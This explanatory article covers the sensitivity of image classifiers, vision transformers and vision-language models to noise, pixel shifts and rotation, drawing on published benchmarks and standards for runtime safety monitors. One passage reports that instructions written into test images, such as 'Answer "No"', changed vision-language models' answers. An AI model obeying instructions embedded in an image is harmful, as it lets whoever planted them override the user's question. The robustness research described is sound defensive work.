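# Sensitivity of AI models to noise, translation and rotation, and how to monitor it

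## What are input sensitivities, and what can a monitor do about them?

Input sensitivity is the tendency of a machine-learning model's output to change, or to become wrong, when the input changes in a way that leaves the correct answer the same or alters it predictably. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the camera moves slightly, tilts by a few degrees, or produces a grainy picture in poor light, but many models give a different answer in one or more of these cases. Which changes affect a model's answer depends on the model's design and training.

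A runtime monitor runs beside a deployed model and raises an alarm when the model's output is unreliable. If engineers know that their model fails on noisy images, they can have a monitor measure the noise in each image. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to measure, what level should trigger the alarm, and what the system should do after the alarm.

A draft standard on assessing neural networks from the joint committee of the two main international standards organisations (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, and stability as the ability to produce an invariant output under specified perturbations (changes to the input). A model can be stable without being robust, for example if it answers "cat" to every picture and is therefore wrong about most of them.

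### Noise, translation and rotation

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models usually work with the same values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A sound recording or a vibration reading is a single row of numbers in order of time, called samples. One second of speech at a typical rate has 16,000 samples.

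Noise is random error added to these numbers. The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation of the error at each pixel or sample. It means little without its scale, because σ = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale is the same noise as σ = 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The errors are usually assumed to follow a bell curve (Gaussian noise). If they do, a pixel with a true value of 128 will read between about 102 and 154 roughly two-thirds of the time at this noise level.

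The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. It is usually given in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. For example, a signal with power 0.25 and noise with σ = 0.05, and therefore power 0.0025, have a ratio of 100, or 20 decibels. If the signal's amplitude falls to a tenth, its power falls to a hundredth, and the same noise gives 0 decibels. So noise that is too weak to notice in a loud recording can drown out a quiet one at the same σ.

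Translation shifts an input without changing it in any other way. For example, a cyclic shift of the row 5, 7, 9, 2 one place to the right moves the last number to the front, giving 2, 5, 7, 9. Researchers like cyclic shifts because they lose no content, but real cameras don't produce them. In a realistic shift, the 2 disappears and new content enters on the left, giving perhaps 4, 5, 7, 9.

Rotation turns an image by an angle. A 30-degree rotation moves a point 10 pixels to the right of the centre to a position 8.66 pixels right of the centre and 5 pixels above it. No pixel sits at 8.66, so the software has to blend neighbouring values. Most software rotations therefore blur the image slightly. Quarter turns of a square image and shifts by a whole number of pixels do not cause this blur.

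### Three kinds of model

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results, which produces a new grid showing where some pattern, such as an edge, occurs. The network stacks many such layers and shrinks the grid between them, either by skipping positions or by pooling, which replaces each small block with its average or maximum. Shifting the image can change the network's answer, even though the same kernel passes over the whole image, because shrinking the grid causes aliasing, the distortion that arises when sampling is too coarse for the fine detail.

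A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide, or 49 if each is 32 pixels wide. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for the patch's position, and repeatedly updates every list using information from all the others. The patch boundaries are fixed, so shifting the image by a few pixels changes the contents of nearly every patch.

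A vision-language model takes an image and text, typically a question, and produces a text reply. Usually an image encoder, often a vision transformer, converts the image into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the question. The answer therefore depends on the question's wording as well as the image, and a weakness in the encoder can carry over into the answer.

Before the model receives an image, software resizes it to the dimensions the model requires, subtracts a fixed mean from the pixel values and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation. These steps also affect sensitivity.

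### When should the output change?

A model *f* is invariant to a change *T*, such as a shift, if its output stays the same when the input image *x* is changed, so that *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). It is equivariant if its output changes in step with the input, so that *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *T*(*f*(*x*)). An image classifier should be invariant to a small shift because it gives one label to the whole picture, while an object detector should be equivariant because it draws boxes around objects. If a pedestrian moves 8 pixels to the right, a box with its left edge at column 40 should now start at column 48. A monitor that counted every change of output as a fault would raise an alarm even though the detector was working properly.

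Whether a vision-language model's answer should change when an image is rotated depends on the question. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, give the example "Is the squirrel climbing up?", whose correct answer can change with rotation. "Is there an elephant in the room?" should get the same answer at any angle. They used a language model to sort a benchmark's questions into these two groups, then rotated the images through a full circle in 30-degree steps. Answers to the orientation questions changed more often, as they should, but a considerable number of answers to the other questions also changed.

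Much smaller changes can have the same effect. When asked whether an image contained two monarch butterflies, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes", but after a cyclic shift of two pixels, barely visible to a person, it answered "no". Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the probabilities behind the answers and found large swings, rather than the small movements around 50% that would be expected if the model were close to undecided.

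### The same noise, different models

The same kind of noise can reduce one model's accuracy much more than another's. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of 1,174 pretrained vision models on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, before and after adding heavy Gaussian noise (σ from 0.2 to 0.44 on the 0-to-1 scale). One vision transformer fell from 78.84% correct to 59.22%, and another fell from 78.42% to 30.50%. Comparing the two models on clean images alone would not have revealed this difference.

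That pair differs in model size, image resolution and training data, so the gap does not by itself identify a cause. The same experiment includes a closer comparison. The weaker model takes images 384 pixels wide, and a sister version with the same design and training recipe takes images 224 pixels wide. The sister version scores lower on clean images (75.46%) but higher under noise (40.34%), so it is the better choice of the two for a noisy camera.

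"Technology" here therefore has to include a model's patch size, kind of pooling, preprocessing and training recipe, as well as its family. Even the fixed number by which the software divides pixel values matters. Some models divide by about 0.26 and others by 0.5, and dividing by the smaller number makes the same noise nearly twice as large when it enters the network.

A monitor's noise limit for one model is a poor guide to the right limit for another, so an engineer who changes the model, or only the resizing step, needs to measure again. In their draft, ISO/IEC also recommend reassessing a network when it moves to hardware with different numerical precision, since this too can affect its robustness.

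### What a runtime monitor can check

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (2025), a survey by Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, covers monitors that run in parallel with a network and leave it unchanged. This avoids retraining and preserves any certification the network already has. Such a monitor can observe the network's input, its internal values while it computes, and its output. The survey concludes that no single monitor covers every risk. Input checks catch obvious anomalies but are less reliable on subtle ones, while output checks are limited because networks tend to give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar situations.

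The question a monitor is used to answer is separate from what it observes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) groups runtime monitoring approaches by three such questions.

- Is the system working within the conditions that its designers stated? These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). For a runway detector in a landing aircraft, they might include a roll angle of at most 10 degrees either way, which also limits how far the runway can appear rotated in the picture.
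- Does the input resemble the training data? If not, it is out-of-distribution (OOD).
- Is this particular model likely to be wrong on this input? If so, the input is out of model scope.

Checks against the ODD, the training distribution and the model's scope can give different results for the same noisy image. Suppose the noise level is σ = 0.1, the specification allows up to 0.15, and every training image was clean. The image is then within the ODD but out-of-distribution. Whether it is within the model's scope depends on the model, and the noisy ImageNet scores compared above show how much two models can differ on that.

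Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) thought that researchers were wrong to target out-of-distribution inputs, so in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* they introduced model scope, the set of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. A perfect monitor would accept exactly those inputs and reject all others, so both the scope and the perfect monitor change when the model changes. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on the task and the training data, so it is at best a proxy for whether the model will answer correctly.

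A classifier for small images in ten categories was right 93.7% of the time on the originals. As the researchers brightened the images in three steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no natural point at which the brightened images stop resembling the training data, and rejecting images at the first step would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The opposite failure is more dangerous. The model can also misclassify an ordinary image, and an OOD monitor that works as intended will let it through.

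This seems a strong argument for judging monitors by the errors they catch, but a weaker one against checking the input at all. Nobody knows the correct answer while the system is running, so the perfect scope monitor cannot exist and engineers have to work with clues. Dario and colleagues also point out that ODD and OOD checks can run before the model does, and that ODD checks, which are mostly plain rules, can be verified and certified. When an alarm comes from the network's internal values, it can be hard to tell whether the data or the model is at fault.

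Papers use these terms differently. Guérin and colleagues treat OOD and model scope as two ways of evaluating the same detectors. Dario and colleagues treat them as categories of monitor, and count anything that reads the model's internal values or output as a scope monitor, including many methods that their inventors published as OOD detectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for inputs where the network's internal representation lacks the features that its final stage relies on. An input that the model gets right by luck would be in scope by the 2022 definition but could be out of scope by this one. The 2022 definition, based on whether the model's output is correct, is the most useful for input sensitivities because it ties the monitor to errors.

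### Random changes and worst-case changes

Sensor noise is accidental, whereas an adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose to make the model fail, often so slightly that a person cannot see the difference. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) puts Gaussian noise and shifted pixels from a faulty sensor in one class of threat, along with fog and darkness. It puts deliberate attacks in another class because they are likely to fool a general-purpose monitor.

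A model whose score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values shows why the difference is so large. Random errors push the score up at some pixels and down at others, and mostly cancel, so noise of level σ typically moves the score by σ times the length of the weight vector. An adversary who knows the weights can make every error push the same way, which moves the score √*n* times as far with the same total energy. For the 150,528 numbers in a 224-pixel colour image, that is a factor of about 388. Many real networks behave roughly like weighted sums over small changes, so an attack can succeed with so little energy that a monitor estimating σ would register an almost clean image.

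Some published figures report a middle case, the worst of a handful of harmless changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried several cyclic shifts, of up to 16 pixels, on each image. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 6% of the shifted images got a changed answer, which is closer to what a randomly jolted camera would produce. But 17% of the original images had at least one shift that changed the answer, which is closer to what a user would find by trying shifts until one changed it. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) also counts images with at least one changed answer, and reports about 37.6% across a set of meaning-preserving changes. It tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, so the figure is no guide to the strongest current systems.

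### From a known weakness to a response

A monitor for a particular sensitivity combines a known weakness, a measurable quantity, a threshold, an alarm and a response. For example, a factory camera's classifier may do badly in noise. Tests on labelled images establish this weakness by giving the sensitivity curve, which plots the error rate against the strength of the perturbation. The measurable quantity is an estimate of the noise level σ, which software can compute from each incoming image without knowing its correct label. The threshold is the σ at which the error rate becomes unacceptable, perhaps with some margin because the estimate is uncertain. The monitor raises the alarm when the estimate exceeds the threshold.

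Monitoring can fail at any of these steps. The model may have a weakness that nobody tested for, or the measured quantity may track the model's errors poorly. If the threshold is too low, the monitor will regularly discard good answers.

The response to an alarm constrains every monitoring step before it. ISO/IEC mention handing control to a human operator. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, describes switching to a simpler back-up built without AI, which may be another controller or may just cut the power. For anything that moves, it adds that the switch must happen while the system can still reach a safe state. In the factory, the camera can send a doubtful part to a human inspector with only a minute's delay. An aircraft close to the runway has only seconds, so the alarm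 must come while the crew can still climb away.

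## Why can a shift of one pixel change a model's output?

Most image models shrink the image on a fixed grid as they process it. Moving the image by one pixel moves its contents relative to the grid, so the model keeps different values when it shrinks the image. The effect appears even in a single row of numbers.

### Pooling and aliasing

Max-pooling in pairs keeps the larger number of each pair. In the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the pairs are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the result is 0, 1, 0, 1. A cyclic shift one place to the right turns the row into 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The pairs are now (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. If a later layer averages these values, it gets 0.5 before the shift and 1 after it. A shift of two places gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the original result moved by one position, so the average is still 0.5.

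The output changes because pooling skips positions, not because it takes the maximum. Suppose the network took the maximum of every neighbouring pair, including the overlapping ones, and wrapped around at the end. The original row would give 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the shifted row would give the same numbers moved one place, so both would average 0.75. Pooling in separate pairs keeps only every second number of these longer rows, which leaves 0, 1, 0, 1 before the shift and 1, 1, 1, 1 after it.

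A layer's stride is the distance between the positions it keeps, and strides multiply through the network. Five layers with a stride of 2 leave one position for every 32 pixels in each direction, so only a shift by a multiple of 32 pixels moves the final grid by whole positions. The strides of the network InceptionResNetV2 multiply to 60. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) therefore expect it to be exactly invariant to only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

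According to the sampling theorem, samples capture a signal completely only if the sampling frequency is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Skipping every second number in the longer row above breaks this rule. The row has an average of 0.75 plus a component that alternates between −0.25 and +0.25 at every place. Keeping every second number catches this component at the same point of its cycle each time, so it looks like a constant. It lowers the average to 0.5 on one grid and raises it to 1 on the other. This false change in the overall level, produced by fine detail, is an example of aliasing.

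When a layer skips positions in a feature map (the grid of values that a layer produces), the skipped values can be interpolated from the remaining ones if the map has no detail too fine for those to capture. Azulay and Weiss call such a map "shiftable" and prove that the sum of its remaining values stays the same when the image shifts. A network that ends by averaging over the whole grid would then be invariant to shifts. But they found that feature maps in modern networks become less shiftable with depth. When they trained classifiers on different layers of three networks, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones.

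### How often classifiers change their answer

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained convolutional networks on pairs of images made from 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The images in each pair differed only by a one-pixel shift. In one procedure, they cut a random square out of each photograph, then moved the square diagonally by a pixel. In another, they shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by a pixel. The first procedure changed the top answer for 6% to 7% of images in three of the networks. The second changed it for 18% to 20% in the same three, and for 29% in a differently trained version of one of them.

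The gap between the procedures comes from training. Developers usually train classifiers on random crops of each photograph, a form of data augmentation, so the network processes the same object in many positions. This does not necessarily teach invariance in general, because photographers tend to centre the subject and fill the frame with it. Nearly all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, show a centred close-up of the dog's face. A network can classify every training image correctly by being invariant only for pictures like these.

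Azulay and Weiss checked this by measuring how similar each test image was to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the model's output for the most typical images, but it did nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even with the cropping procedure used in training. Adding shrunken images on a black background to the training data helped mainly on test images altered the same way. So an engineer who measures shift sensitivity on well-framed photographs is likely to underestimate it for a camera that captures small objects near the edge of the frame.

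### Blurring first, or choosing the grid

The standard cure for aliasing in signal processing is to blur the signal before skipping samples, and in 2019 Richard Zhang added such a blur to convolutional networks. It helped, but less than the theory for simple filters would suggest. The reason lies in the nonlinear steps between layers, and Azulay and Weiss give a small example. Two rows contain a single 1, in neighbouring places:

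| | At the start | After blurring | Every second value | Values below 5 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second row | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 |

Because of the blur, both rows still add up to 8 after the skipping. The last step, which represents the network's nonlinear function, sets low values to zero and leaves totals of 0 and 6. Whether this happens in a real network depends on its learned weights, so blurring can't guarantee invariance. In the tests with shrunken photographs on a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the blurred networks' answers about 15% of the time.

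Removing the strides altogether works. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without them on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories. It was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as the version with strides, at roughly 80%. But without strides, every layer has to process the full grid, which takes too much computation for large images.

Adaptive polyphase sampling, which Chaman and Dokmanić published in 2021, needs less computation and uses the image's content to choose which positions to keep. The pooling example has two possible grids, one holding 0, 1, 0, 1 and the other 1, 1, 1, 1. The method keeps the grid with the larger sum of squares, here the second. A one-place cyclic shift makes the two grids swap places, but the method still keeps the same values.

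*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) takes this further. Its layer finds the largest value in the feature map and centres a fixed set of smooth, wave-like functions on it. The layer then records how strongly the map matches each function and rebuilds a smaller map from those numbers. The functions move with the largest value, so a cyclic shift produces exactly the same small map. They also fade towards the sides, which filters out some of the fine detail that causes aliasing. The methods compare as follows on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common convolutional network.

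| Shrinking method | Answer unchanged by a shift | Correct answers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 90.88% | 91.96% | 0.27 ms |
| Blur before skipping | 98.10% | 94.28% | 0.41 ms |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 100% | 94.48% | 2.56 ms |
| Gaussian-Hermite sampling | 100% | 95.54% | 2.71 ms |

The new layer gives slightly higher accuracy than adaptive sampling on the other networks tested, and equal accuracy on ResNet-20. Both take about ten times as long as max-pooling. The new layer also discards the object's position, which suits classification but not detection, which Singh and colleagues leave to future work.

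A model can also be perfectly consistent yet often wrong. On vertically flipped CIFAR-10 images, the network with Gaussian-Hermite sampling was still 100% consistent but only 49.68% accurate.

Some older networks, such as VGG-16 (2014), are also sensitive to position because they end in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position in the final grid. A feature that counts towards "dog" at the centre may therefore count for less near the edge. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) fed VGG-16's classifier averages taken over the whole grid at several depths. On 160 ImageNet categories with shifts of up to 50 pixels, the original network lost an average of 9 percentage points of accuracy compared with centred images, and the modified one lost 5. Average accuracy across all the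 shifts was about 64% for both.

The averaging did not remove the pooling problem, because an average taken after the skipping can't restore what the skipping distorted. In a separate test on small images of handwritten digits, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues pooled in blocks of 2, 3 or 4 pixels and measured accuracy at each shift. Accuracy rose and fell in a regular cycle, peaking whenever the shift was a multiple of the block size.

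### Patches and position codes

A vision transformer may have no pooling layers, but cutting the image into patches amounts to a convolution whose stride is the width of a patch. With 16-pixel patches, only shifts by a multiple of 16 pixels leave the patches intact, and even then each patch gets a different position code. So even the whole-grid shifts that are safe for a convolutional network can change a transformer's output. Some transformers use position codes that depend only on the distance between two patches, which prevents the problem for whole-patch shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) points out that smaller shifts still change the contents of the patches.

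The size of this effect depends on the task. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) studied tasks that need an answer for every pixel, such as labelling each pixel of a street scene as road, car or pavement. It used models built on DINOv2 and DINOv3, two widely used image encoders. Ercan ran each model four times, with the patch grid shifted by zero or half a patch along each axis, then realigned the outputs and averaged them.

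On the street scenes, this raised the score from 52.90 to 53.53, where 100 would mean perfect overlap between the predicted and true regions. Processing time rose from about 21 to 88 milliseconds per image. Averaging over four ordinary whole-pixel shifts gave 53.22, so about half the gain would have come from any averaging of this kind. For most pixels, then, the position of the patch grid matters little, and the improvement is small for four times the computing. The benefit was larger where position matters more. In one test with DINOv2, the score within five pixels of an object's boundary rose from 24.45 to 26.42. In a task that matches points between two pictures of the same scene, DINOv2's accuracy rose from 24.43% to 28.18%.

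The same dependence on patch boundaries appears in the image encoders of recent vision-language models. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew grids of coloured cells in images 512 pixels wide and trained a small network to recover the colours from the output of an encoder with 16-pixel patches. A grid of 32 by 32 cells puts one cell in each patch, and the colours were fully recoverable from the encoders of both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Rather than falling steadily as the cells got smaller, accuracy had local peaks at 32 and 48 cells per side, where the cells line up regularly with the patches. The colours of cells that straddled a patch boundary were harder to recover than those of cells inside a patch.

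Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the cells rather than shifting the image, but a shift also changes which details straddle a boundary. The encoder explains only part of these models' errors. Most of the loss happened after the encoder when the complete Qwen3-VL-8B model was asked to write out the colours of a 12 by 12 grid. The model got 35% of cells right, about the same as guessing among the three colours.

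### Cyclic and realistic shifts

A guarantee for cyclic shifts does not hold for the shifts that cameras produce, because a new column of pixels enters the picture. That column can change which grid adaptive sampling selects, or contain a new largest value.

Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested the effect of a one-pixel shift in *Lost in Translation*. They resized ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped a 224 by 224 square from each and moved the square by one pixel. They used 1,000 photographs in which the object stayed fully visible wherever the square lay, so a changed answer could not be due to the object being cut off.

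They measured consistency, which is the chance that the output stays the same after a random shift, and worst-case robustness, which is the share of images whose output stays the same under every allowed shift. Worst-case robustness can never be higher than consistency.

Shifman and Weiss also looked at two kinds of output, the label and the representation. The representation is the list of 512 to 2,048 numbers that the network computes before choosing a label. Other software may use it for tasks such as image search. These numbers nearly always change a little after a shift, so the researchers used them to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same category, and checked whether the shift changed which picture they found.

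The table shows their results for realistic one-pixel shifts, converted to the percentage of images whose output changed. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 are encoders trained on very large image collections. The alias-free network is a 2023 convolutional design that is guaranteed to be invariant to cyclic shifts.

| Model | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Retrieved picture, random shift | Retrieved picture, worst shift |
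|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.2% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% |

The best-known result of this work is that the worst one-pixel shift can change which picture leading models retrieve for about 40% of images. A random shift changes DINOv2's label for 2.4% of images. Retrieval is a severe test because 1,300 pictures of the same kind of object include many near-ties, so a tiny change in the representation can swap one for another. The 40% figure is relevant to image search, while the label columns are more relevant to a factory that sorts parts into a few categories.

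Larger shifts change the label more often. When the square could move by up to nine pixels, the worst shift changed DINOv2's label for 15.8% of images.

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Shifman and Weiss propose, which needs no retraining. Software scores every possible crop of a fixed size within the image, using a simple formula that depends only on the pixels in the crop, and passes the highest-scoring crop to the model. If the image shifts by a pixel, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the same one usually scores highest and the model receives identical input. The crop doesn't need to be centred on the object. Even a formula based on a fixed random pattern works, as long as it gives the same crop the same score every time.

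Counting crops gives a guarantee. In an image 224 pixels wide, a crop 140 pixels wide can start in 85 places along each direction. If the image may move by one pixel either way, there are 87 possible places in all, and 83 of them are available after every shift. If the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it survives every shift is at least (83/87)², or about 91%. In general, for an image of width *n*, a crop of width *k* and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the guaranteed robustness is

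((*n* − *k* + 1 − 2Δ) / (*n* − *k* + 1 + 2Δ))².

With shifts of up to nine pixels, the guarantee for the same crop falls to 42%. Real models do better than the guarantee, because a good classifier often gives the same label to two different crops. The method covers only whole-pixel shifts.

Cropping gives the model less of the picture, which lowers its accuracy. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4% in the version shown in the table. Smaller crops give a stronger guarantee but lower accuracy. The drop also varies by model. With the same method, ConvNeXt-T, a small convolutional network, fell from 78.3% to 72.9%. If the camera's picture is larger than the model's normal input, the crop can be as large as that input, and Shifman and Weiss would then expect no loss of accuracy.

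### An alias-free transformer

Crop selection does not change the model, but Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt a vision transformer so that each part preserves shifts. They replaced the single large step that cuts the image into patches with several small convolutions, each followed by a filter that removes detail too fine for the next grid. They also removed the position codes. Before each nonlinear function, they enlarged the grid so that the fine detail the function adds does not alias. After the function, they filtered the result and shrank the grid again.

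The step in which patches exchange information needed a different formula. A standard transformer compares every patch with every other patch. The alias-free version, like the XCiT model it is based on, compares channels, the separate features recorded for every patch. To compare two channels, it multiplies their values at each position and adds up the products over the whole image. A cyclic shift changes the order of the products but not their total, so the result stays the same. It also stays the same for shifts by a fraction of a pixel, as long as no aliasing has occurred.

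The small XCiT model labelled 82.0% of ImageNet's test images correctly, and the alias-free version 81.8%. Random cyclic shifts by whole pixels left the original's answer unchanged 91.4% of the time and the alias-free version's 99.5%. Under the worst shift of up to six pixels in each direction, the original's accuracy fell to 70.9% and the alias-free version's to 81.3%. A third version, with adaptive polyphase sampling, did as well as the alias-free version on these shifts, but half-pixel shifts left its answer unchanged only 94.0% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the alias-free version.

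The alias-free model's guarantee does not hold under realistic shifts, but the model still lost less accuracy than the original XCiT, the version with adaptive sampling, and three other vision transformers. The standard vision transformer lost the most when the crop moved by whole pixels. The main drawback of the alias-free model is the computation it requires. Training it took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 hours for the original. Crop selection is much easier to try for an engineer with an existing model.

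### Vision-language models

The example of the two butterflies comes from visual-question-answering experiments by Rosenfeld and colleagues, who made 27 altered copies of each image. They cyclically shifted eight copies sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, added or cropped away a border on another eight, shrank three slightly, rotated two by 30 degrees, and wrote words across six. The questions had few possible answers, such as yes or no, and the models ran without random sampling, so a changed answer was due to the changed image.

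With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the answer changed for 8% of shifted copies, and 19% of images had at least one changed answer. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. The open models ranged from 4% and 11% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 8% and 24% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The tests of the two commercial models used only 560 images.

The changes are concentrated in a minority of image-question pairs. If each of an image's eight shifted copies had an independent 8% chance of changing GPT-4o's answer, about 49% of images would have at least one change. The actual figure is 19%, and on those images roughly four in ten shifts changed the answer. This concentration fits the same study's finding that stable answers are more often right.

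A model's sensitivity to shifts also depends on the type of question. In tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on another benchmark, at least one shift changed the answer for 31% of images with counting questions, 31% of images with questions about written text, and 14% of images with questions about the scene as a whole. Counting and reading depend on small details, which aliasing and patch boundaries disturb most.

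The study's totals for all 27 changes mix sensitivity to shifts with other weaknesses. At least one change altered GPT-4o's answer for 93% of images, but the copies with words written on them account for nearly all of this. Some of those words were instructions, such as 'Answer "No"', and following an instruction in a picture is a different weakness from being sensitive to shifts.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are no longer current, but a newer model has much the same problem. *Same Answer, Different Representations* tested Qwen3-VL-2B on about 14,000 images. The model's answer changed for 6.2% of the shifted copies, and 16.8% of the images had at least one copy that changed it. The paper also compared sizes within three model families and found that the larger models were more accurate but not more stable.

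The Qwen3-VL-2B results also show why accuracy is a poor measure of shift sensitivity. Shifts turned 694 correct answers wrong and 618 wrong answers correct. Because these changes nearly cancel, comparing only accuracy before and after the shifts would have missed most of them.

Neither study covers the leading commercial models of late 2026, which could have lower rates. An engineer who plans to use one can repeat the measurement on pictures from the intended camera. The measurement needs no labelled data because it only compares the model's answers with one another.

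## Which models fail on rotated images, and why?

Rotating an image about its centre moves the outer parts further than the inner ones. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a one-degree turn moves the corners, which are 158 pixels from the centre, by about 2.8 pixels (158 × π/180), but moves a point 50 pixels from the centre by less than one. So even a barely visible tilt moves the outer parts of the image further than the one-pixel shifts that change some models' answers. Unlike a shift, rotation also changes the direction of every edge.

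### Why turning differs from shifting

A convolutional kernel gives the same response to a pattern wherever it occurs, but only if the pattern keeps its orientation. For example, a 3 by 3 kernel whose rows are all −1, 0, 1 subtracts the left column of a patch from the right one. If the patch contains a vertical edge that is bright on the right, with every row reading 0, 1, 1, the kernel gives 3. If the edge moves by a pixel, the 3 moves with it. Rotating the patch a quarter turn counter-clockwise changes its rows to 1, 1, 1, then 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, and the kernel gives 0.

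The network may well have another kernel that responds to horizontal edges, but nothing in its design makes later layers treat the two responses alike, so the network has to learn each pattern separately in each orientation.

Vision transformers have no built-in protection against rotation either, because a quarter turn gives each patch a different position code and also turns the patch's contents. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) compared how four image encoders represent a written character before and after it is rotated. The two representations stayed similar up to about 30 degrees and generally became less similar at larger angles, most of all in DINOv2.

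Training could make up for this, but most training photographs are upright. A network trained on thousands of upright horses and very few rotated ones is barely penalised for failing on the rotated ones. The centred photographs of terriers cause the same problem.

A third cause is how software rotates an image. Rotating it by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees leaves blank corners and a slight blur. For a square image in a fixed frame, the blank corners cover about 7% of the frame at 10 degrees, 15% at 30 degrees and 17% at 45 degrees. The software can fill these corners with black, or crop them away and lose some of the scene. A test at 30 degrees therefore also tests the model on blur and black triangles. A tilted camera produces neither, because its corners fill with more of the scene.

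### Searching for the worst small turn

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known early experiment, which combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width in each direction. The researchers tested each image at every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all. They counted an image as correct only if the classifier got every combination right.

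| Images | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy under the worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

A randomly tilted camera lowers accuracy much less than this search does, although even random choices from the same range lowered it by up to 30%. The black corners and lost edges do not explain the drop, because the results were similar when the researchers first placed each image on a larger black canvas so that rotating it cut nothing off.

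Researchers usually find adversarial examples by following the slope of the model's error towards a maximum. That worked poorly for rotations and shifts because the error has many separate peaks as the angle and shift vary. A model that classifies a picture correctly at two angles may still fail at an angle between them, so testing only the ends of a permitted range can miss failures. Engstrom and colleagues also found that training a network to resist worst-case changes to pixel values did not make it resist rotations.

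These classifiers are old, so the 3% and 31% figures can't be used to estimate how often current models fail on rotated images. The experiment is still useful, mainly for its method and the remedies that followed.

### Training on turned images

The simplest remedy is rotation augmentation. Each time the software loads a training image, it rotates the image by a random angle from a chosen range, such as −30 to 30 degrees. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the matching point in the original and blends the four nearest pixel values. It then fills the empty corners, keeps the label and trains the network on the result. For an object detector, it must also rotate the bounding boxes.

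Augmenting the training data with rotated images makes correct answers more likely within the chosen range of angles, but doesn't guarantee a correct answer for any particular image. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, augmentation largely solved the problem for handwritten digits. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under the worst combination of rotation and translation only from 31% to 34%, and it sometimes lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

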